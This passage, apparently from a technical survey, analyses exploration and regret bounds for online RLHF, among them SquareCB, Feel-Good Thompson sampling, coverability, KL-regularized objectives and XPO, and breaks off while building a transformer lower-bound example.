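1. Every candidate other than b contributes gap(a)/(λ + 2γ·gap(a)) to the first term. This is at most 1/(2γ), so the first term is at most (K−1)/(2γ).
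2. Since z ≤ 1/(2γ) + γz²/2 for every number z, the second term is at most 1/(2γ) + (γ/2)·E[e(a)²].
3. The third term equals −e(a\*) − gap(a\*). By a similar inequality, −e(a\*) is at most (γ/2)·p(a\*)·e(a\*)² + 1/(2γp(a\*)). By the definition of p, the last fraction is λ/(2γ) + gap(a\*). The two gaps cancel, which leaves at most K/(2γ) + (γ/2)·E[e(a)²].

The rule takes this form to produce the cancellation in the third step. The learner rarely tries a candidate with a low estimate, so that estimate may be far too low. But the error adds no regret until the candidate's true reward closes the gap to b, and under the rule the probability of trying a candidate falls only in inverse proportion to that gap.

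The proof treats f̂ and f\* as arbitrary lists of K numbers, so the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) for each prompt is at most K/γ for every reward class and every reference model, including mixtures. For K unrelated responses, the lower bound of Foster and colleagues has the same order. With C = K, the regret bound for Estimation-to-Decisions is of order √(K·T·log |F|) for any sequence of prompts. The candidate responses can count as part of the prompt, so they may come from a model that changes during training.

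For a single neuron with d = 768 and a cover at scale 10⁻⁴, the estimation complexity is about 7,600. With K = 8, the bound 2√(K·T·log |F|) then becomes informative after about 240,000 rounds. The same holds for the threshold neuron, even though a learner who may play any direction needs more than 10⁴¹ rounds. The two results are consistent because eight random directions almost certainly all earn zero under the threshold neuron, so the regret against the best of them is zero from the first round.

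The network of width 1,000 and depth 60 has an estimation complexity of order 2.5 × 10¹⁰, so the same calculation gives about 8 × 10¹¹ rounds. But the inequality depends only on the estimator's actual error, which may be much smaller than the covering number suggests. If the mean squared error on the drawn responses is v, the average regret is at most 2√(K·v) with the best γ. For K = 8, a root mean squared error of 0.1 gives a weak bound of 0.57. Guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 requires a root mean squared error of about 0.018.

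RLHF developers usually refit the reward function in batches. If prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Simchi-Levi and Xu's version of SquareCB has nearly the same regret bound as the original and needs only ordinary least squares, refitted at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on.

The argument also works for comparisons. Suppose the learner draws both responses independently by inverse gap weighting. Adding a constant to all K estimates changes neither the probabilities nor the regret, so we can choose the constant that makes E[e(a)] zero. Then E[e(a)²] is half the expected squared error in the predicted reward difference between the two responses. For rewards in [0,1], the squared Hellinger distance is at least 1/26 of that squared error. The DEC per prompt is therefore at most 13K/γ, provided that the reference is a reward function, such as an average of other reward functions.

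### Optimism with two candidates

The eluder dimension can remain exponential even with two candidates per prompt, because it is defined over sequences of prompt–response pairs. If the packed direction θ_j is one of the candidates for prompt j, the sequence of N actions for the threshold neuron becomes a sequence of N prompt–response pairs.

In this case, the optimistic algorithm can itself have large regret. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives an example with an abstract reward class, and threshold neurons can reproduce it. In d + 1 dimensions, take the neurons with threshold 0.4 and weight vectors (0.8·θ_i, 0.6), for i from 0 to N. Prompt j, for j from 1 to N, offers two responses:

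- a safe one with embedding (0, …, 0, 1), which earns 0.2 under every neuron;
- a risky one with embedding (θ_j, 0), which earns 0.4 under neuron j and 0 under all the others.

Suppose neuron 0 is the true reward function, so the safe response is always better. When prompt j first arrives, neuron j still fits all past data perfectly. An upper-confidence-bound learner therefore plays the risky response and incurs regret of 0.2. For d = 160, its total regret after going once through all 22,000 prompts is at least 4,400. With K = 2 and log |F| of about 10, SquareCB's regret bound for the same rounds is about 1,300, apart from the constant in the estimation error, and it grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of prompts. Drawing the prompts at random hardly helps the upper-confidence-bound learner. In 22,000 random draws it sees about 63% of the prompts, so its regret is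 about 2,800.

### Feel-Good Thompson sampling

Posterior sampling can also achieve the bound for K candidates, after a change to the posterior. Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, measures its exploration by the decoupling coefficient. Fix a prompt, let q be any distribution over reward functions, and write a_f for the best candidate under f. The coefficient is the smallest D such that, for every q and every μ > 0,

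E_f[ f(a_f) − f\*(a_f) ] ≤ μ·E_{f,g}[ ( f(a_g) − f\*(a_g) )² ] + D/(4μ),

where f and g are independent draws from q. The left side is the error of each function at its own best candidate. On the right, an independent draw chooses the candidate, as if someone else had collected the data. The information ratio makes a similar comparison between the diagonal of a table and all its entries.

With K candidates, D is at most K. Let p(a) be the probability that a is the best candidate under a function drawn from q. If a is the best candidate under f, the error of f at a is at most 1/(4μp(a)) plus μp(a) times the squared error. The functions with best candidate a have total probability p(a), so their contribution to the average error is at most 1/(4μ) plus μp(a) times the average squared error at a over all functions. Summing these bounds over the K candidates gives the inequality that defines D,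 with D = K.

For the threshold neuron, let q be uniform on the packed neurons θ₁, …, θ_N, with θ₀ as the truth. The left side is then 1/2 and the average squared error is 1/(4N), so D must be at least N. In this case, D exactly equals the number of actions.

The coefficient bounds the regret from overestimating rewards, but a posterior sample can also be too pessimistic. In Zhang's example, one response earns 1/2 under every function. The other earns 1 under the true function and at most 0.4 under each of the remaining |F| − 1 functions. Starting from a uniform prior, the learner plays the first response until it draws the true function, and it learns nothing from these rounds about which function is true. The draw takes |F| rounds on average, and each round before it has a regret of 1/2.

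Feel-Good Thompson sampling removes this problem by giving function f the posterior weight

prior(f) · exp( −Σ_s [ η·( f(x_s,a_s) − r_s )² − λ·max_a f(x_s,a) ] ),

where r_s is the observed reward and the maximum is capped at a constant. The last term rewards functions that predict a high best reward on past prompts. In the example, the true function's weight grows by a factor of e^(λ/2) per round relative to the others, so it dominates after about 2·log |F|/λ rounds. With η = 1/4 and λ of order 1/√T, Zhang proves that the expected regret is at most

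4·√( (K + 2)·T·log |F| ).

The bound holds even when an adversary chooses each prompt after seeing the history, and it holds for a fixed true reward, not just on average over a prior.

Zhang also covers infinitely many responses if the reward has the form ⟨w(x), φ(a,x)⟩, where φ is a known map into m dimensions. The decoupling coefficient is then at most m, for rewards bounded below by a constant. The unknown function w can be a network of any depth, and how it processes the prompt x does not affect the bound. The response a must enter through the fixed features φ, so the result excludes reward models that also learn their representation of the response.

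Two later papers extend the method. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) adapts it to comparisons, where the bonus depends on the chosen responses and requires a separate decoupling argument. *Variance-Aware Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) generalizes the coefficient to obtain smaller regret when rewards are less noisy. For general reward classes, it bounds the new coefficient by a form of the eluder dimension, but this bound is not useful for neurons.

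### Best-of-n sampling

All these guarantees compare the learner with the best candidate on the list, so they are less useful when that candidate is poor. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses to a prompt and a reward function selects the one with the highest score. Let B be the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability that the initial model gives an optimal response. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that, with the true reward function, best-of-n misses the optimal responses with probability at most B/n, so n of order B/ε is enough for a failure rate of ε.

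Suppose the model gives an optimal response to each prompt one time in 100. Eight samples include an optimal response only 7.7% of the time, and it takes about 230 samples to reach 90%. More candidates also slow learning. For a single neuron with d = 768, SquareCB's bound on the average regret falls to 0.1 after about 24 million rounds with 8 candidates and about 700 million with 230.

At the other extreme, the list could contain every string of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. No response is then missing, but K is about 10⁴⁷, and the bound becomes informative only after about 3 × 10⁵¹ rounds. Having a finite number of responses therefore helps only if that number is small.

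Errors in the reward model also matter more as n grows. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the regret of best-of-n is at least about 0.17·√n times the root-mean-square error of the reward model. If that error is 0.1, the lower bound is 0.05 for n = 8 and 0.25 for n = 230. The bound 2√(K·v) for inverse gap weighting also grows like the square root of the number of candidates, but v can shrink during training because the method occasionally shows raters a good response that the reward model wrongly ranks second. Strict best-of-n never shows them that response, so the mistake can persist indefinitely.

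Sampling candidates from the model during training is also risky because training can make the optimal response rare. Huang and colleagues construct an example in which the initial model gives this response with probability at least 1/6. Under REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, that probability becomes exponentially small in 1/√ε before the policy comes within ε of optimal, even though the expected reward rises throughout. A KL penalty towards the initial model does not prevent this. SquareCB's guarantee would still hold for candidates from such a model, but the best of eight candidates would usually be mediocre.

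### Coverability

The number of candidates is a crude measure if the learner considers only some of the possible policies. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with coverability. Suppose prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and let d_π(x,a) be the probability that prompt x arrives and policy π answers with a. The coverability of a set of policies Π is the smallest C for which a single distribution μ over prompt–response pairs satisfies

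d_π(x,a) ≤ C·μ(x,a) for every policy π in Π and every pair (x,a).

The learner does not need to know μ. An equivalent formula is

C = Σ_{x,a} max_π d_π(x,a).

The sum cannot exceed C because each term is at most C·μ(x,a) and μ adds up to 1. Conversely, dividing the maxima by their sum gives a distribution μ that attains this value.

- With K = 8 candidates per prompt, C is at most 8, however many prompts there are.
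- If one prompt in 1,000 allows 1,000 responses and every other prompt allows only one, C is about 2, because the sum averages over prompts.
- For all strings of 10 tokens and all policies, C is about 10⁴⁷.
- For the sphere packing, with one policy for each of the N directions, C equals N.

C can also be small when there are many responses, for instance if every policy stays close to a fixed reference policy. The distribution μ must cover more than the best policy. Setting μ to the best policy's own distribution always covers that policy with C = 1, but the learner does not know that distribution.

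#### Why the reward class drops out

Xie and colleagues connect coverability to regret through the sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC). Let g_t = f_t − f\* be the error of the learner's function in round t, and let d_t be the distribution of prompts and responses under its policy. The SEC is the largest possible value of

Σ_t ( E_{d_t}[g_t] )² / max( 1, Σ_{i<t} E_{d_i}[g_t²] )

over all sequences of T functions and policies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the errors E_{d_t}[g_t] is at most the square root of the SEC times the sum of the denominators. This implies the inequality that defines the generalized eluder coefficient (GEC), with the SEC as k, so the GEC is at most the SEC.

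The SEC is at most 4C + 8C·log(1 + T) for every reward class with values in [0,1]. In the proof, z denotes a pair (x,a), and D_t(z) = Σ_{i<t} d_i(z) is the expected number of times the learner has seen z before round t. A pair z is in its burn-in phase until D_t(z) reaches C·μ(z). We split each error E_{d_t}[g_t] into two parts, one from pairs in burn-in and one from the rest. The squared error is at most twice the sum of the squares of these parts.

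1. In round t, the burn-in part is at most the probability of drawing a pair in burn-in, and so is its square. Over all rounds, a pair z collects less than C·μ(z) of this probability before its last burn-in round and at most C·μ(z) in that round. The squares therefore add up to at most 2C.
2. For the other pairs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the square of the error by Σ_z d_t(z)²/D_t(z) times Σ_z D_t(z)·g_t(z)². The second factor is exactly the summed error on past data, which cancels against the denominator of the SEC. The reward function drops out at this step.
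3. After burn-in, D_t(z) is at least half of D_t(z) + C·μ(z). Since d_t(z) ≤ C·μ(z), what remains is at most 2C·Σ_z μ(z)·Σ_t d_t(z)/( D_t(z) + C·μ(z) ). The inner sum is at most 2·log(1 + T), because each of its terms is at most twice the increase in log( D_t(z) + C·μ(z) ). The total is at most 4C·log(1 + T).

The proof uses only that g_t lies between −1 and 1, so the bound holds for networks of any width, depth or activation. In the packing, each of the N neurons contributes 1/4 to the SEC, so the SEC is at least N/4. Since C equals N there, this agrees with the exponential lower bound on regret.

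The optimistic algorithm GOLF, by Jin and colleagues, then has regret of order √(C·T·log |F|), up to logarithmic factors in T. For C = 8 and a million rounds, the bound on the SEC is about 900, so SquareCB has the better guarantee when there are only a few candidate responses. Coverability is more useful when there are many but the policies overlap.

The Bellman eluder dimension cannot replace the SEC here. It averages a function's error over prompts before squaring it, so positive and negative errors can cancel, and a wrong function can appear to fit past data. Xie and colleagues give an example with C at most 6 in which this dimension grows linearly with the number of functions.

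#### Random prompts and chosen prompts

GOLF is also optimistic, but it avoids the failure in the example with a safe and a risky response because it picks one function before it sees the prompt. It picks the function with the highest average predicted reward among those that fit the data. In the example, this is some neuron i that disagrees with the truth only at prompt i. If prompts are uniformly random and GOLF knows their distribution, it loses 0.2 with probability 1/N per round, or about 0.2 in total over N rounds. The learner that chose a new function for each prompt lost about 2,800. Step 2 of the proof fails if the learner chooses the function after seeing the prompt, because g_t then combines pieces of many functions, and its error on past data can be large even if each of those functions fits the data well.

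An adversary who chooses the prompts can make GOLF fail too, by sending prompt i whenever the learner has picked neuron i. The learner then loses 0.2 in each round until it has ruled out all N neurons. The inequality d_t(z) ≤ C·μ(z) in steps 1 and 3 fails because all of d_t now lies on a single prompt, and no distribution μ can give high probability to N different prompts at once. Every new prompt has its own burn-in phase, so the total loss is of order N instead of C. SquareCB and Feel-Good Thompson sampling avoid this because their inequalities hold for each prompt separately.

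#### Uses of coverability since 2022

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* uses coverability to bound the SEC in online RLHF. He and Zhou (2026), in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, use it for a learner that must protect its users' data. Their privacy condition limits how much one user's data can change what the algorithm does for everyone else. For one-step problems, the regret is of order

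√( C·T·log |F| ) + (C·T)^(3/5)·( log |F| / ε )^(2/5),

up to logarithmic factors, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The algorithm updates its policy only once per batch of rounds. It draws a reward function at random and favours functions that fit the data and predict high rewards, much like Feel-Good Thompson sampling. Their analysis also gives a coverability bound for batched learning without privacy, which is closer to how developers run RLHF.

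Coverability can also overstate the difficulty because it treats every string as a separate response. If each of 100 policies always gives its own paraphrase of the same answer, C is 100, although there is nothing to explore. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) notes a similar limitation of its "coverage profile", which relates pre-training to post-training. The profile depends only on the probabilities a model assigns to responses, and the paper proposes semantic versions that would account for the model's learned representations.

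## Staying close to a reference model

In RLHF, the policies a learner considers usually overlap because the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. With this penalty, exploration bounds hold for every network and don't depend on its eluder dimension, but the learner also has less to discover by exploring.

### The penalized objective

With a penalty of strength β, the value of a policy π is

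J_β(π) = E_{a∼π}[ f\*(x,a) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

averaged over prompts x. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, who write 1/η for β, state the maximizer in closed form:

π\*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp( f\*(x,a)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = E_{a∼π_ref}[ exp( f\*(x,a)/β ) ].

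To check this, solve the formula for π_ref and substitute the result into the penalty. The objective becomes

J_β(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL( π ‖ π\* ),

again averaged over prompts. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. The best achievable value is therefore β·log Z, and the regularized regret of a round is exactly β times the KL divergence from the learner's policy to the optimal one.

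Every reward function f in the class F defines a policy of this form, called a Gibbs policy, with f in place of f\*. A learner who knows that the true reward is in F only needs to consider these policies.

### A coverage bound for every network

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R. Then exp(f/β) and its average Z both lie between 1 and e^(R/β), so the ratio of a Gibbs policy's probability to the reference policy's is between e^(−R/β) and e^(R/β) for every response. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* states this bound for R = 1 and uses it to analyse a learner that does not explore deliberately.

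The upper limit also bounds coverability. If we take the reference policy as the covering distribution, no Gibbs policy gives any response more than e^(R/β) times its probability under the reference policy, so C ≤ e^(R/β). The argument uses only the range of the reward, so the bound does not depend on the network's width, depth or activation. For R = 1, the bound is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 5 × 10⁸ at β = 0.05.

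The regret bound for coverability also holds for the penalized objective. In each round, the learner picks the function f_t with the highest penalized value among those that fit the data, and plays its Gibbs policy π_t. By optimism, the true optimal value is at most the value that f_t predicts for π_t. The same penalty appears in the predicted and actual values of π_t and cancels, so the regret of the round is at most E_{π_t}[ f_t − f\* ]. The sequential extrapolation coefficient bounds the sum of these errors, so the total regret is of order √( e^(R/β)·T·log |F| ), up to logarithmic factors.

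For one neuron with d = 768 and an estimation complexity of 7,600, this bound becomes informative after about 170 million rounds at β = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. At β = 0.05, it takes about 4 × 10¹² rounds. Both figures are the same whether or not the neuron has a threshold. Without the penalty, however, a learner who may play any direction needs more than 10⁴¹ rounds for the threshold neuron at this dimension.

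### A rare good response

To see where the difficulty went, simplify the threshold neuron to a reward of 1/2 on a set of responses and 0 elsewhere. Let q be the probability that the reference policy gives to this set. The optimal policy gives it probability

q·e^(1/(2β)) / ( 1 − q + q·e^(1/(2β)) ).

This is close to zero when e^(1/(2β)) is much smaller than 1/q, and reaches one half when the two are about equal. Putting all the probability on the set gives a reward of 1/2 and a penalty of β·log(1/q), so the reward exceeds the penalty only if β is below 1/(2·log(1/q)).

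If the reference policy is uniform on the sphere and the threshold is 1/2, q is at most e^(−d/8). The optimal policy can then concentrate on the rewarding cap only if β is at most about 4/d. Rewards here range from 0 to 1/2, so the coverage bound is e^(1/(2β)). This bound reaches e^(d/8) at β = 4/d, which is about where the optimal policy starts to use the rare responses.

The change is abrupt. For d = 160 and q = e^(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, the values are as follows.

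| β | Coverage bound | Optimal policy's probability on the set | Regret per round of the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 148 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.025 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 0.50 | 0.017 |
| 0.02 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.993 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | nearly 1 | 0.30 |

At β = 0.05, a learner that never leaves the reference policy has a total regularized regret of about 2 after a million rounds. It has not found the cap, but finding it would barely improve the regularized objective. At β = 0.01, finding the cap improves the objective by 0.30 per round, but by the earlier search argument, every algorithm has probability at least one half of not finding it within 240 million rounds.

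The penalty therefore removes the need to find rare responses without making them easier to find. Under ordinary regret, which has no penalty, the learner at the reference policy still loses almost 1/2 in every round. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret need not have good ordinary regret.

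A low regularized regret gives some guarantee on ordinary regret. Restricting the reference policy to the good set incurs a penalty of β·log(1/q), so the ordinary regret of a round exceeds its regularized regret by at most that penalty. For the penalty to be at most 0.1 when d = 160, β must be at most 0.005, and at β = 0.005 the coverage bound is about 3 × 10⁴³.

The packing of the sphere shows that the coverage bound is nearly tight until it reaches the number of responses. Take the N packed directions as the only responses, a uniform reference policy, and one neuron for each direction. Each Gibbs policy favours its own direction, and adding up these largest probabilities gives a coverability of

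N·e^(1/(2β)) / ( N − 1 + e^(1/(2β)) ).

For d = 160, where N is about 22,000, the actual coverability is 147 at β = 0.1, about 11,000 at β = 0.05 and almost exactly N at β = 0.02. It is thus close to the smaller of e^(1/(2β)) and N.

### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Coverability can be far below e^(R/β) when the good response is rare under the reference policy but there are few alternatives to try. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* introduces an algorithm, XPO, for which this difference matters. XPO modifies online DPO, which repeatedly fits a policy to comparisons and draws new responses from that policy. Taking logarithms in the formula for π\* shows why DPO needs no separate reward model:

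β·log( π\*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ) = f\*(x,a) − β·log Z(x).

The left side equals the reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when a person compares two responses to the same prompt, so the policy can serve as the reward model.

In each round, XPO draws one response a from its current policy and another, ã, from the reference policy, and asks which is better. It then picks the policy π in its class Π that minimizes

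α·Σ_i log π(ã_i|x_i) − Σ_i log σ( β·log( π(a_i⁺|x_i)/π_ref(a_i⁺|x_i) ) − β·log( π(a_i⁻|x_i)/π_ref(a_i⁻|x_i) ) ),

where a_i⁺ is the preferred response of pair i and a_i⁻ the other one. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first is new, and it lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy. By the identity above, a policy that gives a response of known reward a lower probability implies a larger β·log Z, which is the best achievable value. The term therefore favours policies that imply a high optimal value, as optimism requires.

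The guarantee is that after T rounds the best policy found falls short of the optimal regularized value by at most order

(V + R)·e^(2R) · √( C·log(|Π|T/δ)·log²T / T ),

where C is the coverability of Π and V/β limits how far the logarithm of any response's probability may move from its value under the reference policy. The factor e^(2R) is again the cost of nearly certain comparisons. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that Π contains the optimal policy. It contains no eluder dimension, so it applies to neural rewards. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes C as best-case coverage, as opposed to the possibly poor coverage of the reference policy.

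The limit on probabilities implies C ≤ e^(V/β), but for small β the theorem is useful only if C is much smaller than this. A problem with one prompt and two responses shows how large the difference can be. For every β below about 0.087, some reference policy gives the better response so little probability that online DPO is likely to miss it. With constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in its first e^(1/(8β))/2 rounds (about 134,000 at β = 0.01) falls short by at least 1/8. Coverability is at most 2 because there are only two responses, and the number of rounds XPO needs does not grow exponentially in 1/β.

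XPO has no such advantage on the packing, because coverability rises to about N once β is small enough for the optimal policy to favour a single direction. Optimism helps a learner try a neglected response, but when N responses are equally neglected, it gives no information about which one is good.

The experiments are preliminary. Three iterations of XPO, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, gave a length-controlled score of 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, XPO scored 27.2 and iterative DPO scored 24.9. These gains could be noise, since runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the minimum of its objective, which is non-convex in practice.

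### What the base model must already cover

The two-response example distinguishes the number of comparisons from the reference policy's coverage of good responses. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) also studies how many responses the learner must generate. It measures coverage by the largest ratio of π\*(a|x) to π_ref(a|x), which is roughly how many responses one must draw from the reference policy to see a good one. The ratio is again at most e^(R/β), and unlike coverability, it depends only on the optimal policy and the reference policy.

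The rewards are linear in fixed d-dimensional features, as in a language model with all but the last layer frozen. The learner can see a response's features or ask for its reward only after sampling that response from the reference policy or another policy in the class.

For such rewards, XPO needs only on the order of d²/ε² labelled responses to come within ε of optimal, even if the reference policy covers good responses poorly. But the number of samples cannot be small in general. For R = 1, Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm must either label at least one eighth as many responses as exist or draw at least a constant times

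min( e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C₀ )

samples, where C₀ is the allowed coverage ratio. The hard case has one prompt and a single hidden response with high reward. A policy with parameter θ is unlikely to produce it unless ⟨θ,θ\*⟩ is at least 1 − β. The learner can search for such a θ, which takes exponentially many attempts in d, or draw from the reference policy until the response appears.

The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, nearly reaches this limit by drawing more samples instead of collecting more labels. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and collects rewards only when the difference between their features points in a direction the labelled pairs do not yet cover. Only polynomially many pairs can be new in this sense, however many the algorithm draws. A second phase fits the reward and samples from a Gibbs policy that leaves out predictions in uncovered directions.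 It does this by drawing responses from the reference policy and rejecting most of them. For R = 1, d = 768 and β = ε = 0.05, the number of labels is of order 240 million, ignoring logarithms. The number of samples is polynomial in the coverage ratio and the number of labels.

Foster and colleagues also show that extra computation at sampling time is necessary in this setting. An algorithm that, like XPO, explores only with policies from the class and returns one of them cannot in general be both data-efficient and polynomial-time, even if its running time is allowed to grow polynomially with e^(R/β).

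The saving in labels depends on linearity, which lets the learner discard a new response based on its features alone. With threshold neurons, the learner cannot tell from the features which packed direction is good. When β is small enough for the rare response to matter, poor coverage therefore increases the number of labels needed as well as the number of samples.

### Logarithmic regret

All the regret bounds so far grow like √T. With the KL penalty, regret can grow logarithmically in T instead, because the loss from a wrong reward estimate is quadratic in the error. The regularized regret is β·KL(π‖π\*), which is about Var(e)/(2β) for two Gibbs policies whose rewards differ by a small error e. With β = 1 and errors of +0.1 and −0.1 on equally likely halves of the responses, the loss is about 0.005. Without the penalty, errors of this size can make the learner choose a response that is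 worse by up to 0.2.

After t rounds of informative data, the squared error is of order log |F|/t, and these terms add up to log |F|·log T. The remaining difficulty is ensuring that past data are informative about the responses that matter now. Most published proofs use the eluder dimension for this step.

Zhao and colleagues add an exploration bonus to the estimated reward and then play the corresponding Gibbs policy. Their regret is at most of order

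(1/β) · E · log(|F|T/δ),

where E is an eluder dimension. Since E is exponential for both test neurons, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for neural rewards.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* drops the bonus. Its learner fits the comparisons by maximum likelihood, draws one response from the resulting policy and the other from the reference policy, and relies on the randomness of both for exploration. For general preferences, which need not come from a reward function, its bound is of order e^(1/β)·E·log(|F|T/δ), where F is here a class of preference functions. Wang and colleagues point out that the full bound, in the paper's appendix, includes a term with e^(9/β). The bound is exponential in 1/β and also contains an eluder dimension, even though the limit e^(1/β) on probability ratios already bounds coverability.

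#### Removing the eluder dimension

Wang and colleagues use that limit to remove the eluder dimension. For rewards in [0,1], any two Gibbs policies give a response probabilities that differ by at most a factor of e^(2/β). The estimate's mean squared error under the policy that matters now is therefore at most e^(2/β) times its error under any earlier policy. Averaging over all t − 1 earlier rounds gives an error of order e^(2/β)·log(|F|T/δ)/t, and summing over t gives

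Regret ≲ (1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log( |F|T/δ ).

Among these logarithmic bounds, this one does not contain an eluder dimension and applies to any network. Its order is the same for direct rewards and Bradley–Terry comparisons, but the exponent rises to 3/β for general preferences.

This logarithmic bound is smaller than √( e^(1/β)·T·log |F| ) only when T is large enough. For one neuron with d = 768, ignoring constants and logarithms, that takes about 150,000 rounds at β = 1 and about 8 × 10¹⁸ rounds at β = 0.1. With its published constants, the logarithmic bound at β = 0.1 drops below T after about 10¹⁷ rounds.

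The guarantee for greedy sampling is better than the bound of Zhao and colleagues when e^(2/β)·log T is below the eluder dimension. For the threshold neuron, the packing shows that the eluder dimension is at least e^(d/16). Ignoring the log T factor, the guarantee for greedy sampling is therefore better whenever β is above 32/d, which is 0.042 for d = 768. Wang and colleagues ran a simulation with three prompts, three responses and five reward functions. Greedy sampling had lower regret than the optimistic algorithm under strong and moderate regularization, but higher regret when regularization was very weak. The simulation tests the effect of β, but it has too few responses and functions to test the dependence on the size of the class.

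#### Why the exponential factor remains

Some exponential dependence on 1/β is unavoidable in a bound that otherwise contains only log |F| and log T. Take N packed directions as responses, with a uniform reference policy and one neuron per direction, and set β so that N = e^(1/(2β)). The optimal regularized value is then about β·log 2. A learner that has not yet tried the right direction earns an average of at most 1/(2N) per round, and it needs more than N/2 rounds with probability at least one half. Its expected regret over those rounds is at least about

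0.17 · β · e^(1/(2β)),

although log |F| is only 1/(2β). For d = 160, the packing has the required size at β = 0.05, and the regret is at least about 190. The same formula gives 2.5 × 10⁸ at β = 0.02, with a correspondingly larger packing. A better algorithm may reduce the exponent 2/β, but it cannot remove the exponential factor for all classes of this kind.

Ji and colleagues determine the rate up to logarithmic factors for K actions with arbitrary, unrelated rewards. Their optimistic algorithm has regret of order (K/β)·log²T when 1/β is at most √(T/K), and of order √(KT·log T) when the penalty is weaker. The corresponding lower bounds are (K/β)·log T and √(KT). The general theorem of Zhao and colleagues gives K²/β on this problem because it multiplies the eluder dimension by the estimation complexity, and both are of order K. The sharper analysis removes the extra factor of K, which comes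 from counting the same difficulty twice.

### Other penalties

The factor e^(R/β) is specific to the KL penalty used so far. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* analyses penalties of the form

β · E_{a∼π_ref}[ g( π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ) ]

for a convex function g. With g(u) = u·log u, this is the usual penalty. For suitable g, the optimal ratio u = π\*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) solves g′(u) = ( f\*(x,a) − λ(x) )/β, where λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because of its eluder dimension, the paper's regret bound is of no use for either neuron, but the formula for the optimal policy is enough to compute how rare a response the learner has to find.

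Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), corresponds to g(u) = −log u, and the optimal ratio is u = β/(λ − f\*). For the simplified threshold neuron, λ must exceed 1/2, so responses outside the rewarding set together get probability less than 2β, and the set gets more than 1 − 2β, however small q is. At β = 0.1, the set's probability is more than 0.8, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁷ under the usual penalty for d = 160. Forward KL penalizes a policy for dropping the reference policy's responses, but it barely penalizes putting most of the probability on a new one.

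The learner then faces the full search problem again. Until it finds the cap, it loses at least about 0.24 per round at β = 0.1, and for d = 160 it has about a 50% chance of not finding the cap in 240 million rounds. No bound for forward KL can be polynomial in d for this class at a fixed β.

A mixture of KL and chi-squared penalties, g(u) = u·log u + (u − 1)², has the opposite effect. The optimal ratio satisfies log u + 2u − 1 = (f\* − λ)/β. Since the average ratio under the reference policy is 1, some response has a ratio of at most 1, and the right side differs by at most R/β between any two responses. So every ratio, and therefore coverability, is at most 1 + R/(2β). For R = 1, this bound is 6 at β = 0.1 and 11 at β = 0.05, compared with 22,000 and 5 × 10⁸ under the usual penalty.

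The penalty cancels in the optimistic argument for any g, so the regularized regret is of order √( (1 + R/(2β))·T·log |F| ) for every network, up to logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in 1/β and the estimation complexity. But the learner can also ignore far more of the rare responses. For the threshold neuron with d = 160, the optimal policy puts half its probability on the rewarding cap only if β is about 10⁻⁹.

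## Transformer reward models

A limited search of arXiv up to late 2026 found no direct bound on the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), the generalized eluder coefficient (GEC) or the information ratio of a class of transformers. Theorems on online RLHF usually take the complexity of the reward class as given, as *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* does with the Bellman eluder dimension. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves a regret bound for a language model that learns to imitate posterior sampling, but its complexity term is for a kernel that models the reward, not for a class of transformers.

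A lower bound is easy to construct, however, and it already applies to a single attention layer.

### A secret string

Let a response consist of H tokens from a vocabulary of size V, and fix a secret string s of the same length. Write m(a) for the number of positions at which response a matches s, and define the reward

f_s(a) = relu( m(a) − (H−1) ).

This is 1 if a = s. Any other response matches in at most H − 1 positions, so its reward is 0.

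In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021), a transformer layer averages value vectors with softmax weights, applies an activation such as ReLU, and multiplies by an output matrix. The scalar output is a linear readout of the layer's output at a summary token added to the input. Such a layer can compute f_s as follows.

1. Give every pair (position h, token v) its own coordinate, and represent token v at position h by a 1 in that coordinate. The summary token gets one more coordinate.
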